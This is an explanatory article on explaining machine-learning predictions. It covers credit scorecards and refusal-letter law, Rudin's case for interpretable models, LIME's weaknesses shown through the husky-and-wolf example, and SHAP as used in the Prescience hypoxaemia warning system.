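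### Testing the tools that lenders buy

A lender can do the arithmetic by hand for a linear formula, but usually relies on software for a model with hundreds of features and many interactions. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), a study by the nonprofit research organisation FinRegLab and researchers from Stanford University, tested whether such software picks the right features. It covered tools from seven companies, along with free ones, on credit models ranging from simple logistic regressions (linear formulas whose output is converted into a probability) to neural networks.

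The researchers assessed whether the features a tool named drove the model's predictions, whether the results were consistent, and whether the output would be useful for a refusal letter. One can test whether a tool's list is faithful to the model by changing the named features and measuring how much the predicted risk of default changes. If changing randomly chosen features has just as large an effect, the list does not show which features drove the prediction.

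Some tools did reliably identify features that mattered, for complex models as well as simple ones. No tool was best on every test, however, and the quality of the results depended considerably on which tool a lender chose and how the lender set it up. Lenders therefore can't claim that faithful reasons are technically impossible, but buying an explanation tool does not by itself satisfy the requirement of accuracy. The tests concern the step from model to features. They can't settle which baseline a lender should use, because neither baseline is a mistake.

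### Scorecards

A lender can avoid the need for such tools by using a model that people can read. The traditional one in credit is the scorecard, which divides each feature into bands, gives a fixed number of points for each band and adds them up. The invented lender might replace its formula with this one, and require 60 points:

| Feature | 0 points | 10 points | 20 points | 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
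| Income (thousands of dollars) | under 30 | 30–44 | 45–59 | 60 or more |
| Debt ratio (percent) | 45 or more | 35–44 | 25–34 | under 25 |
| Missed payments | 2 or more | 1 | – | 0 |

The refused applicant gets 10 + 0 + 30 = 40 points. They can check the sum, see that they are 20 points short, and look for the easiest way to gain them. An income of 60 would be enough, and so would a debt ratio of 34%, or an income of 45 with a debt ratio of 44%. A scorecard therefore contains every counterfactual. It works better than the three weights of the original formula because points use the same units for every feature, and because the table shows the applicant's band next to the others.

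SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, moved in this direction in March 2026, when it introduced a score that uses 12 criteria in place of about 250. They include the age of the person's oldest credit card, the time at their current address and any payment defaults. The total runs from 100 to 999, and consumers can see their points for each criterion and add them up. If SCHUFA has the wrong moving date for someone, that person can see the error and how many points depend on it. Dun & Bradstreet Austria gave CK no comparable breakdown.

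A SCHUFA score is only part of a lending decision. A bank may combine it with the customer's income and set its own cutoff, so someone could recalculate their score exactly and still not know why the bank refused them.

Even with a full scorecard, the principal reason depends on the baseline. Compared with the maximum score, which is probably how most people would read the table, the invented applicant lost 30 points on the debt ratio and 20 on income. Compared with the applicant at the pass mark, who has 30, 0 and 30 points, the invented applicant lost 20 points on income and none on the debt ratio. But the refused applicant can now see both comparisons, so the lender's choice of baseline matters much less.

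### Should lenders use only models that people can read?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues for interpretable models because any explanation of a complex model simplifies it. If the explanation agreed with the model in every case, it could replace the model. So the explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it is right for 90% of applicants, it misleads the other 10%, and applicants cannot tell which group they are in.

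This argument is strongest against methods that fit a simple imitation to a complex model. It is weaker against contributions, which can add up exactly to the score and still leave out most of what the model does. The −1.0 and −0.1 in the example are correct, but many different models could produce them, and only the formula shows which one the lender used.

Rudin's more contested claim is that, contrary to a common assumption, a readable model doesn't have to predict worse than a complex one when the features already mean something, such as income or missed payments. For many such datasets, a large number of different models predict about equally well, and a set that large probably includes a simple one. Finding it can take more computation and more knowledge of the subject than training a complex model.

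In 2018 the scoring company FICO ran a contest in which teams were to build a complex model of whether people would repay home-equity credit, and then explain it. Rudin's team decided that the data did not call for a complex model. It submitted a simpler model that combines related features into a few sub-scores and then adds those up into a total, and reported that this was about as accurate as the best complex models. The model therefore already does the grouping that a lender would otherwise do when writing the refusal letter.

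One contest with a few dozen features does not prove the general claim, and a broader comparison partly contradicts it. *Benchmarking State-of-the-Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring* (Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues, 2015) compared 41 methods on eight credit datasets and found that several complex methods predicted default significantly better than logistic regression, the industry standard. A small improvement is worth a lot of money across millions of loans, and some of the benefit goes to applicants whom a cruder model would wrongly refuse. But logistic regression is not the best readable model available, so the comparison overstates how much accuracy a lender loses by using a readable model.

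In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) model a regulator that can either restrict lenders to simple models or allow complex ones and audit them using simplified explanations. In their model, the restriction is inefficient if the best way to predict is complex enough and the lender's interests are not too far from the regulator's. Explanations that summarise a model's average behaviour are also a poor basis for an audit, and it is better to target a specific concern, such as a racial disparity. This is a good argument about supervision, but it is less relevant to a refused applicant, who cannot audit the lender and wants to know about one decision.

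Zachary Lipton raises a different objection in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), that a linear model is not automatically readable. Nobody can follow one with thousands of features, or with features that engineers have heavily transformed to raise accuracy. SCHUFA's reduction from about 250 criteria to 12 therefore matters at least as much as its use of points. Experiments covered in a later section show that even short formulas do not always help readers as much as designers expect.

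The disagreement is largely about whether a readable model can do as well as a complex one on a particular lender's data, and the lender can find out by trying to build one. Rudin's milder proposal is that anyone who introduces a complex model should have to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. This seems hard to object to, because it would show how much accuracy the complexity adds, and a lender with a real gain could still make its case.

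### The law since 2025

US law does not require readable models, but in 2022 the CFPB came close to telling lenders not to use models they cannot explain. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. In a later circular, the CFPB told lenders that they could not rely on the checklist in the sample forms if the listed reasons did not specifically and accurately reflect the real ones.

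The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. This probably affected the risk of enforcement more than the law. The circulars interpreted section 1002.9, which is still in force, as is the commentary that tells lenders to name the factors they actually scored. A lender that cannot work out its reasons for a refusal is still not exempt from giving them.

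The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) left those requirements unchanged. It amends sections 1002.4, 1002.6, 1002.8 and 1002.15 and parts of the commentary, but not section 1002.9 or the commentary on it. The revision does, however, limit how applicants can challenge a stated reason. Someone whose letter gave "length of residence" could previously have argued that this factor, though it looked neutral, disproportionately harmed a protected group without good justification. The regulation now states that ECOA does not provide for such claims, although the Fair Housing Act and some state laws still may. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*, the change took effect on 21 July 2026, and a lawsuit in Washington, DC seeks to overturn it.

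The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the state's 2024 AI law and covers lending as well as jobs, housing, insurance and other important decisions. From 1 January 2027, a company whose automated system materially influences a decision against someone must send them, within 30 days, a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. The person can ask what types of personal data the company used and where the data came from, correct errors, and request a human review to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the "principal factors" behind the output, but the act expressly does not require the company to disclose "model weights".

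A lender can use its federal refusal letter for this purpose only if the letter also meets the state's requirements. The state left the details of those requirements to the attorney general, and lenders objected to the first draft of the rules. In *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026), the American Financial Services Association, which represents consumer lenders, complained that the draft would make companies disclose risk scores, inferences about the person and any factor that led to automatic refusal. It proposed instead a standard sentence telling applicants that an automated system was used to "generate electronic scoring metrics and evaluate your credit application".

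Applicants would learn almost nothing from that sentence, although they would still get the federal reasons alongside it. The objection to naming automatic-refusal factors is weak, since federal commentary already requires lenders to name them. AFSA's point about the form is stronger. A lender that uses the federal model form unchanged is safe from claims that the form breaks Regulation B, and it could lose that protection by adding Colorado's text. AFSA therefore wants that text to go on a separate sheet.

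The association also asked the state to treat fixed rules, such as a bankruptcy trigger or a minimum credit score, as evidence that a model did not materially influence a decision. This makes sense for a bankruptcy but is odd for a minimum score, because the score is itself the output of a model. A lender could also put most of its automated refusals outside the act by describing them as applying a cutoff.

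Colorado published an interim draft of its AI rules on 6 October. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), the draft called for notices that give the principal reasons for the outcome and any score or inference the company used, with the underlying data. The Colorado Department of Law adopted final rules on 19 November. The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that they extend to loan servicing and debt collection, although lenders objected to including referrals to collectors. A company that refuses a human review as commercially unreasonable must support that claim with specific evidence.

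Enforcement may start late because xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued to block the act. The law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask for an injunction. Under a court order, the attorney general cannot enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Refused applicants cannot enforce it themselves, because the act gives them no new right to sue.

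## A husky classified as a wolf: LIME

Rudin's complaint that an explanation simplifies the model applies most directly to local surrogates, which are simple models that imitate a complex one near a single input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known local surrogate method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). "Model-agnostic" means that LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works the same way on any model. The example that made LIME famous is a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately made bad.

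The classifier was trained to tell wolves from huskies on only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Its features came from an early layer of Inception, Google's image-recognition network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. It therefore classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A list of the classifier's weights would not have revealed the problem, because the weights apply to the outputs of Inception's layer, and none of those has a name like "snow".

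### From a photograph to a few patches

LIME splits the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It then makes many copies of the photograph and switches off a random selection of patches in each one by painting them a flat colour. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "wolf". Finally, it fits a linear model that predicts this probability from which patches were left on, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and highlights the patches that raised the probability most. The standard software, which Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) analyse in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, makes 1,000 copies, gives each patch an even chance of staying on, and usually shows the user five patches.

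Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the altered copies z. Here f(z) is the classifier's output for a copy, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which patches are on. The imitation g(z′) is a starting value plus one weight for each patch that is on. The squared difference penalises g for disagreeing with the classifier, and π(z) determines how much each disagreement counts:

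π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. With a small σ, only nearly intact copies matter.

Ω(g) penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if g uses at most K patches and to infinity otherwise, which limits the explanation to K patches. Finding the best K patches exactly would take too long, so they pick patches with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak weights to zero, and then refit the weights of the chosen patches. The standard software uses ridge regression by default, which only discourages large weights.

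An invented photograph with just two patches, the snow and the husky's face, is small enough to work out by hand:

| Snow | Face | Probability of "wolf" |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.9 |
| on | off | 0.9 |
| off | on | 0.1 |
| off | off | 0.5 |

If the four copies count equally, a patch's weight is the average probability with the patch on minus the average with it off. The snow gets 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6 and the face gets 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. These weights are contributions, and the flat colour is the baseline.

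### Twenty-seven graduate students

Ribeiro and colleagues showed 27 graduate students ten of the bad classifier's predictions, without explanations. Eight were correct. The other two were a husky on snow that the classifier had labelled a wolf, and a wolf without snow that it had labelled a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photographs with LIME's patches and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

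| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is good evidence that people who know what a misleading pattern is can recognise one when an explanation shows it to them. All the students had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, and Ribeiro and colleagues chose them because the task required some familiarity with misleading patterns. Even so, 25 of the 27 students mentioned the snow and 3 trusted the classifier, so at least one must have done both.

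The experiment had no comparison group that answered twice without seeing explanations, so some of the change may come from being asked again, though that probably can't account for 13 more students mentioning the snow. A bigger limitation is that the study didn't include a good classifier, so we can't tell whether the explanations made the students more discerning or only more suspicious.

Another experiment in the same paper partly fills this gap. Crowd workers without expertise in machine learning compared two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist. One was 94.0% accurate on held-out posts but 57.3% accurate on new web pages, because it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting". The other scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Workers who saw the words that mattered most to each classifier were good at picking the one that did better on the web pages.

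In both experiments the researchers knew beforehand what was wrong. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues cite the wolf example as one reason people expect explanations to uncover hidden flaws. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. None of the three kinds of explanation tested gave useful help to participants who had not been warned about possible misleading patterns. For participants who had been warned, only a method that measures how much a model relies on a concept chosen by the user helped, and only when the pattern was visible.

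The study didn't test LIME, so it doesn't refute Ribeiro and colleagues, and *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may work for unknown patterns after all. But the students had an unusual advantage, because their ten photographs included both of the mistakes that revealed the classifier's reliance on snow. A developer checking a real classifier might not have such photographs.

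### The width of the neighbourhood

The face in the invented photograph got a weight of −0.2, although hiding it in the original leaves the probability at 0.9. The face matters only when the snow is hidden. Narrowing the neighbourhood, so that each hidden patch cuts a copy's weight in the fit to a ninth, shrinks the face's weight to −0.04 and raises the snow's to +0.76. Both results are correct for their own neighbourhoods, but the user usually sees only one, without knowing how wide its neighbourhood is.

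The width can matter even when the model is a linear formula. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, studied a slightly simplified version of LIME for tabular data, such as loan applications. It divides each feature into bands, usually four, and records whether a sample falls in the same band as the applicant. For linear models, they derived the weights that LIME approaches as the number of samples grows. Each weight is proportional to the model's own weight on that feature, and features that the model ignores get zero, as one would want.

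However, the constant of proportionality differs between features and depends on the width. In one of Garreau and von Luxburg's tests, the model was 10 times the first feature minus 10 times the second, so the two mattered equally, but LIME gave them weights of about 11.4 and −4.1. When they changed the width from 1 to 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation. They advise against reading much into the size of the weights. Their *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) extends the analysis to the default software and finds that LIME can also produce misleading artefacts for models that divide the data into boxes.

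### The choice of patches and colours

LIME can miss a patch that matters if the flat colour replacing it is too close to the original. Garreau and Mardaoui show that, for a linear image model, a patch's weight is the sum of its pixels' contributions relative to the replacement colour. By default, the software replaces each patch with the patch's own average colour. Clean snow is almost uniformly white, so this would barely change the photograph, and LIME could give the snow a weight near zero. Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out their patches, which removes the snow, but someone who repeated the husky example with the default setting might miss the model's reliance on it.

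In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight ways of choosing the replacement colour for a photograph of a sticking plaster, and the plaster never ranked as the most important patch.

LIME's weights also depend on where the patch boundaries fall. Garreau and Mardaoui analyse a detector that fires only if a whole shape is visible. If the shape fits in one patch, that patch gets a weight of 1. If it is spread over four patches and the neighbourhood is wide, each gets about 1/8, so the total falls to about a half. Even a sliver of the shape in a second patch halves the first patch's weight.

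Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, found that the choice of patches can determine whether LIME reveals a shortcut. They trained a network on scans of invoices, forms and other documents, many of which carry identification codes that give away the category. In a sample of 60 scans, LIME ranked the code first in 15 when the patches followed the blocks of text. With SLIC, a common way of splitting natural photographs into patches, the code was among the top five in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. SLIC merges the small code with the blank paper around it, whereas snow fills a large part of a photograph.

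### Different answers on repeated runs

Because LIME switches patches off at random, running it twice on the same photograph can give two different explanations. In the invented example, a run that drew only the first three rows of the table would give the snow +0.8 and the face 0. A run that drew only the last three would give the snow +0.4 and the face −0.4.

Two patches allow four combinations, and LIME could try them all. Garreau and Mardaoui's photographs had about 60 patches on average, which allow more than a billion billion combinations, and LIME tries 1,000. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the weights converge as the number of copies grows, but for 60 patches and the default width, their guarantee requires roughly 10⁴⁰ copies, before the proof's other factors. Tan, Tian and Li's *GLIME* (2023) gives a guarantee for original LIME in which the required number of copies grows exponentially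 with the number of patches. Fewer copies may be enough, so the practical question is how much repeated runs differ at the sample sizes people use.

Telnoff and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two runs put the patches in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The software's default patches scored 0.43, SLIC patches 0.79, patches that followed the blocks of text 0.93, and a plain grid of 16 rectangles 0.98. Agreement improved with more copies, and improved faster with fewer patches, since LIME then has fewer weights to estimate.

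The grid gave the most repeatable explanations, but not the most accurate ones. Hiding its top-ranked regions lowered the network's confidence more slowly than hiding the top-ranked blocks of text.

### The gap between the imitation and the model

In the two-patch example, with all copies counting equally, the imitation's prediction for the full photograph is 0.4 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.8, while the classifier's is 0.9. More copies would not close this gap, because a sum of separate weights can't express that the face matters only when the snow is absent. Garreau and von Luxburg show that for tabular data the error generally stays above zero even when the model is linear, because LIME replaces exact values with bands. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* that LIME, unlike SHAP, doesn't guarantee that contributions add up to the prediction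 minus the average.

Ribeiro and colleagues knew about the problem. One of their examples is a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no choice of patches can explain. They suggested measuring how well the imitation fits the altered copies and showing the user the result, but the familiar display of a few highlighted patches omits that measurement. The fit can be poor. Telnoff and colleagues found that the imitation accounted for between 22% and 57% of the variation in the network's output near the scan, depending on the patches.

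The original paper has better results on faithfulness. LIME recovered over 90% of the features that mattered in two kinds of readable model. But these models used at most ten features per prediction, so a short list could describe them almost completely.

Even if LIME imitated the classifier perfectly, its explanation would describe the classifier, not wolves. This is easier to forget when the features are sales figures or customer records than with the husky. Ragodos and colleagues examined 150 business research papers that used LIME or SHAP and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data from explanations of a model.

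### Proposed repairs

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists nearly 50 variants of LIME, many of which try to fix these weaknesses. OptiLIME chooses the width automatically to balance stability against fit. S-LIME estimates how many copies it needs for a stable answer. DLIME replaces random samples with real neighbours from the training data, and BayLIME can add prior knowledge to the regression. GLIME draws its samples closer to the original input.

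Lindl and colleagues replaced the flat colours with an image-generating network that fills each hidden patch with plausible background. The copies were much more realistic, and LIME then ranked the sticking plaster first. But the network sometimes redrew the hidden object from traces left at its edges. In one photograph it restored a cluster of rose hips until the researchers widened the hidden area by eight pixels. The explanation now also depends on the quality of this second model, since an older network produced copies less realistic than those made with flat colours.

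It is hard to say which repair is best. Knab and colleagues report that about half of the variants have no available code, and that many papers compare their variant only with the original LIME. A variant that removes the randomness gives the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong. An easier improvement would be to run LIME several times and report the agreement between runs, the fit, the width and the choice of patches. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices.

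### LIME in recent comparisons

LIME does well in some recent tests and badly in others, largely depending on the model. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) trained networks on artificial data with 20 features, where the correct contributions were known. When the true rule was linear, LIME's ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the correct one, just behind Katakam's own method and ahead of SHAP at 0.64. When the rule depended on products of features, LIME's correlation fell to 0.23, the lowest of the five methods, compared with 0.47 for SHAP. It also gave 63% of the total credit to features that had no effect. The two-patch example shows the same weakness on a smaller scale. On two real datasets, of incomes and credit card defaults, the five methods were nearly tied.

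In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), LIME ranked features slightly more faithfully than SHAP, scoring 0.71 against 0.63 on Californian house prices and 0.31 against 0.29 on wine quality. Correlations between features make such rankings harder to get right, and the usual random sampling ignores them. One version of SHAP fits the same kind of local linear model as LIME but weights the samples differently, so the comparison is partly between two settings of the same method.

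On images, *Playing the network backward* (2026) gives LIME a score of 0.93 on a test of whether the most highlighted point falls on the labelled object, against 0.56 for a simple method based on the network's gradients. But on a test that alters the highlighted pixels and measures the effect on the network, LIME did no better than the simple method. The tests measure different things, and a faithful explanation of the husky classifier would fail the first one because it would highlight the snow instead of the animal.

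## Low-oxygen warnings during surgery: SHAP

Unlike LIME's weights, the contributions from SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, always add up to the prediction minus the baseline. An early test of whether such explanations help people came from anaesthesia. *Explainable machine-learning predictions for the prevention of hypoxaemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2018) describes Prescience, a system that estimates a patient's risk of hypoxaemia, or low blood oxygen, and lists the factors that raise or lower it. Su-In Lee, who co-wrote both papers, recalls in a University of Washington article that anaesthetists asked for the list because they were "not really satisfied with just a prediction" and wanted to know why.

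*Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (2017), a preprint the team posted a year earlier, gives the example of a patient whose odds of hypoxaemia in the next five minutes are 2.4 times the normal odds. A high body mass index multiplies the odds by 1.9, a low tidal volume (the amount of air in each breath) by 1.4 and various other factors by 1.2, while a normal pulse multiplies them by 0.75. The factors multiply because Prescience computes contributions to the logarithm of the odds, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds. The anaesthetist can't change the patient's weight during the operation but may be able to change the breathing.

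### Five anaesthetists, with and without help

Lundberg and colleagues used the records of 53,126 operations at two Seattle hospitals between 2012 and 2014. They counted a blood oxygen saturation of 92% or lower as hypoxaemia. One model predicts, before an operation, whether the patient will have hypoxaemia at any point during it. Another predicts whether hypoxaemia will occur in the next five minutes. It uses 3,905 features and was trained on about eight million examples. Both are gradient boosting machines, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. The five-minute model has 1,242 trees, too many for anyone to follow by reading them.

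To test the system, the team replayed recorded operations to five practising anaesthetists, who rated the risk in 198 cases before surgery and at 523 moments during it. Each anaesthetist saw only the patient's data in about half of the cases, and also saw Prescience's score and explanation in the rest. Three had this help with one half of the cases and two with the other half, so nobody judged the same case twice. The preprint reports the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a case that led to hypoxaemia got a higher risk rating than one that didn't, and is 0.5 for guessing.

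| Prediction | Anaesthetists alone | Anaesthetists with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

This is a large improvement, but five people working from recordings is a small basis for extrapolation. The paper estimates that if anaesthetists now anticipate 15% of hypoxaemia events, they could anticipate 30% with Prescience, or about 2.4 million more a year in the United States. Lundberg and colleagues call their work an initial attempt and say it needs trials during live operations.

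The study can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the score, because the anaesthetists always saw both or neither. Someone who ignored the explanation and copied the score would have reached 0.83 before surgery, well above the 0.76 that the five anaesthetists achieved, so the score alone could account for the whole improvement. The explanations may have helped, by persuading sceptical doctors to accept a good score, or hurt, by giving them reasons to override it. The preprint reports that when the anaesthetists moved away from Prescience's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. A third condition, with the score but no explanation, would have separated the two effects.

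Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, found no prospective trial that compared AI with explanations against AI alone on outcomes around surgery. They also point out that doctors already act on devices whose workings they can't inspect, such as pulse oximeters, when there is enough evidence that the devices help. So a warning system might not need explanations if its score is good enough and doctors follow it.

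A larger trial, on different outcomes, was less encouraging than the Prescience test. *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement* (Fritz, King and colleagues, 2022) describes its design. Clinicians who monitored operations remotely rated each patient's risk of death and of acute kidney injury. For a random half of the patients, they could see a model's predicted probabilities and the features that contributed most, with their Shapley values. *Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) reports the results for 5,071 patients and 89 clinicians. Their predictions of death had an AUC of 0.793 with the display and 0.780 without it, and their predictions of kidney injury had AUCs of 0.734 and 0.688. Neither difference was statistically significant, although clinicians agreed with the model more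 often when they had the display.

The trial doesn't rule out a useful effect. Fritz and colleagues decided beforehand that an improvement of 0.07 would matter in practice, and the confidence intervals for both outcomes extend beyond that. The trial also can't isolate the effect of the explanation, because the control group saw no display.

### Splitting a joint effect

Prescience's trees have no single weight for each feature, unlike a linear formula, and one feature's effect can depend on the others. The same becomes true of the invented lender's model if we add a rule that subtracts 0.6 from the score when income is under 40 and the debt ratio is over 40. The refused applicant, with an income of 35 and a debt ratio of 50, triggers this rule. This applicant and the average one both have 0 missed payments, so only two features differ.

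| Features set to the applicant's values | Score |
|---|---|
| None (the average applicant) | 0.5 |
| Income only | −0.1 |
| Debt ratio only | −0.5 |
| Both | −1.7 |

Income's share depends on whether it changes before or after the debt ratio. If income changes first, the score falls by 0.6, and the debt ratio then lowers it by another 1.6. If the debt ratio changes first, the score falls by 1.0, and income then lowers it by another 1.2. The feature that changes second gets the whole penalty, and there is no reason to prefer either order, so SHAP averages them. Income gets (−0.6 − 1.2) / 2 = −0.9 and the debt ratio gets (−1.0 − 1.6) / 2 = −1.3. These add up to −2.2, the difference between −1.7 and 0.5.

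The idea comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a way to divide the winnings of a team among its members. SHAP treats the features as the team and the prediction as the winnings. For M features, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not include i, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the prediction when the model has only the features in S, and the second bracket is how much the prediction changes when i is added to S. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, this fraction is always 1/2, as in the example.

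### The conditions that single out the formula

Lundberg and colleagues justify this formula by four conditions that a fair division should meet:

- Efficiency: the contributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline.
- Symmetry: two features that have the same effect in every combination get the same contribution.
- Null effects: a feature that changes nothing in any combination gets 0.
- Linearity: if a model is the sum of two models, each feature's contribution is the sum of its contributions in the two.

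Shapley proved that only one division meets all four conditions, and the loan example shows why. By linearity, we can treat the score as a sum of separate parts, one for each feature and one for the penalty. Only income affects the income part, so income gets the full −0.6 and the other features get 0. Likewise, the debt ratio gets the full −1.0 from its own part. The penalty applies only when both features have the applicant's values, so the two are interchangeable and must get −0.3 each. The totals are again −0.9 for income and −1.3 for the debt ratio. The general proof also splits the prediction into parts that each need a particular group of features, and shares each part equally within its group.

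The equal split is the most debatable step. The applicant's debt ratio is 10 points over its limit and income is 5 under its own, yet each takes half of the penalty. That is a reasonable convention, but it isn't part of the lender's rule. An applicant who learns that income contributed −0.9 also can't tell that a third of this comes from a joint penalty that would disappear at an income of 40.

A simpler method is to replace one feature with typical values and measure how much the prediction changes. Lundberg and colleagues used this to check Prescience's explanations and found strong agreement for two features, with an R² of 0.92 for exhaled carbon dioxide and 0.81 for the oxygen level in the air the patient breathes. (R² is 1 when one measure perfectly predicts the other.) The two methods differ when features interact. For the refused applicant, the simpler method gives −1.2 for income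 and −1.6 for the debt ratio, which counts the penalty twice and overshoots the total by 0.6.

### Computing the contributions

The formula needs a prediction for every combination of features. Two features have four combinations and ten have 1,024. Prescience reduces the number of combinations by treating related features as one. For example, it groups several moving averages of the patient's blood oxygen level with a measure of how much that level has varied. But even 65 groups would have more than ten billion billion combinations.

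Prescience therefore estimates the sum. It evaluates the combinations with the highest weight in the formula and stops when the estimate is stable enough. It replaces missing features with values from 20 typical records that summarise the dataset, rather than drawing on the whole dataset. According to the preprint, this gives stable results for thousands of features in under five seconds. Another estimator, Kernel SHAP, resembles LIME, but its sample weights are chosen so that the answer approaches the Shapley values.

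TreeSHAP, an algorithm for models made of decision trees, does not need to sample combinations of features. Linearity lets it explain each tree separately and add the results. Each tree in Prescience's five-minute model is at most six questions deep, so it has at most 64 end points. Each end point depends on at most six features, which have at most 64 combinations. All 1,242 trees therefore need at most about five million small calculations for each reference patient, which a computer can do quickly. TreeSHAP organises the work more efficiently than this, but it also relies on each end point depending on only a few features.

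### What it means to remove a feature

The formula depends on v(S), the prediction when the model has only some of its features. But most models can't run with an input missing, so SHAP has to fill it in, usually with values from other people.

SHAP can draw the missing values from the whole population or only from people who share the remaining values. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the first method interventional and the second observational, while other papers call them marginal and conditional. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods agree only when the features are independent.

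To see why, drop the lender's extra penalty and suppose there are only two kinds of applicant. Half are like the refused one, with an income of 35 and a debt ratio of 50, and half have an income of 65 and a debt ratio of 10. The average income is still 50 and the average debt ratio is still 30. If we know only that an applicant's income is 35, an independent draw gives a debt ratio of 50 or 10 with equal probability, so the average score is −0.1. A conditional draw always gives 50, because everyone who earns 35 has that debt ratio, so the score is −1.1.

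| How the missing value is drawn | Score knowing only income | Score knowing only debt ratio | Income's contribution | Debt ratio's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| Conditionally | −1.1 | −1.1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Both rows add up to −1.6, and both meet the four conditions for their own version of v. The conditional method gives the features equal credit because either can be inferred from the other. It can even give credit to a feature the model never uses. If the lender's formula were only −0.05 × debt ratio, the conditional method would give income −0.5 and the debt ratio −0.5, whereas the independent method would give 0 and −1.0. Using the conditional answer in a US refusal letter would be a serious mistake, because the lender has to name the factors it actually scored.

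The independent method has a different problem because it creates people who don't exist, such as an applicant with an income of 35 and a debt ratio of 10. Prescience receives both a heart rate from the electrocardiogram and a pulse rate from the oximeter. If independent draws replace one and keep the other, they can produce a patient with a heart rate of 60 beats a minute and a pulse rate of 120. The training data contain few or no such patients, so the model's output for them may be meaningless, but it is still included in the average.

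Lundberg and colleagues' preprint mixes the conditional and independent methods. The goal is to approximate what the model would predict if it were retrained without the missing features. This is close to the conditional method, because a retrained model would use the remaining features to estimate the missing ones. But the procedure fills in values from other patients' records without checking that they fit the remaining features, which is the independent method. Grouping the features of each time series reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it.

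The independent method seems the better default for explaining what a model does, because it never credits a feature the model doesn't use. The conditional method instead shows how much we learn about the likely prediction from each fact. Users often don't know which method they are using. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that fixing the mathematical problems requires further complexity, such as reasoning about which features cause which. Wang and colleagues warn that SHAP can divide credit arbitrarily between overlapping measurements, such as systolic and mean blood pressure.

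### Irrelevant features with high scores

In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), the computer scientists Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang raise a more basic objection, which would apply even if the features were independent and the calculation exact. They argue that Shapley values can rank a feature that is irrelevant to a prediction above the features that determine it.

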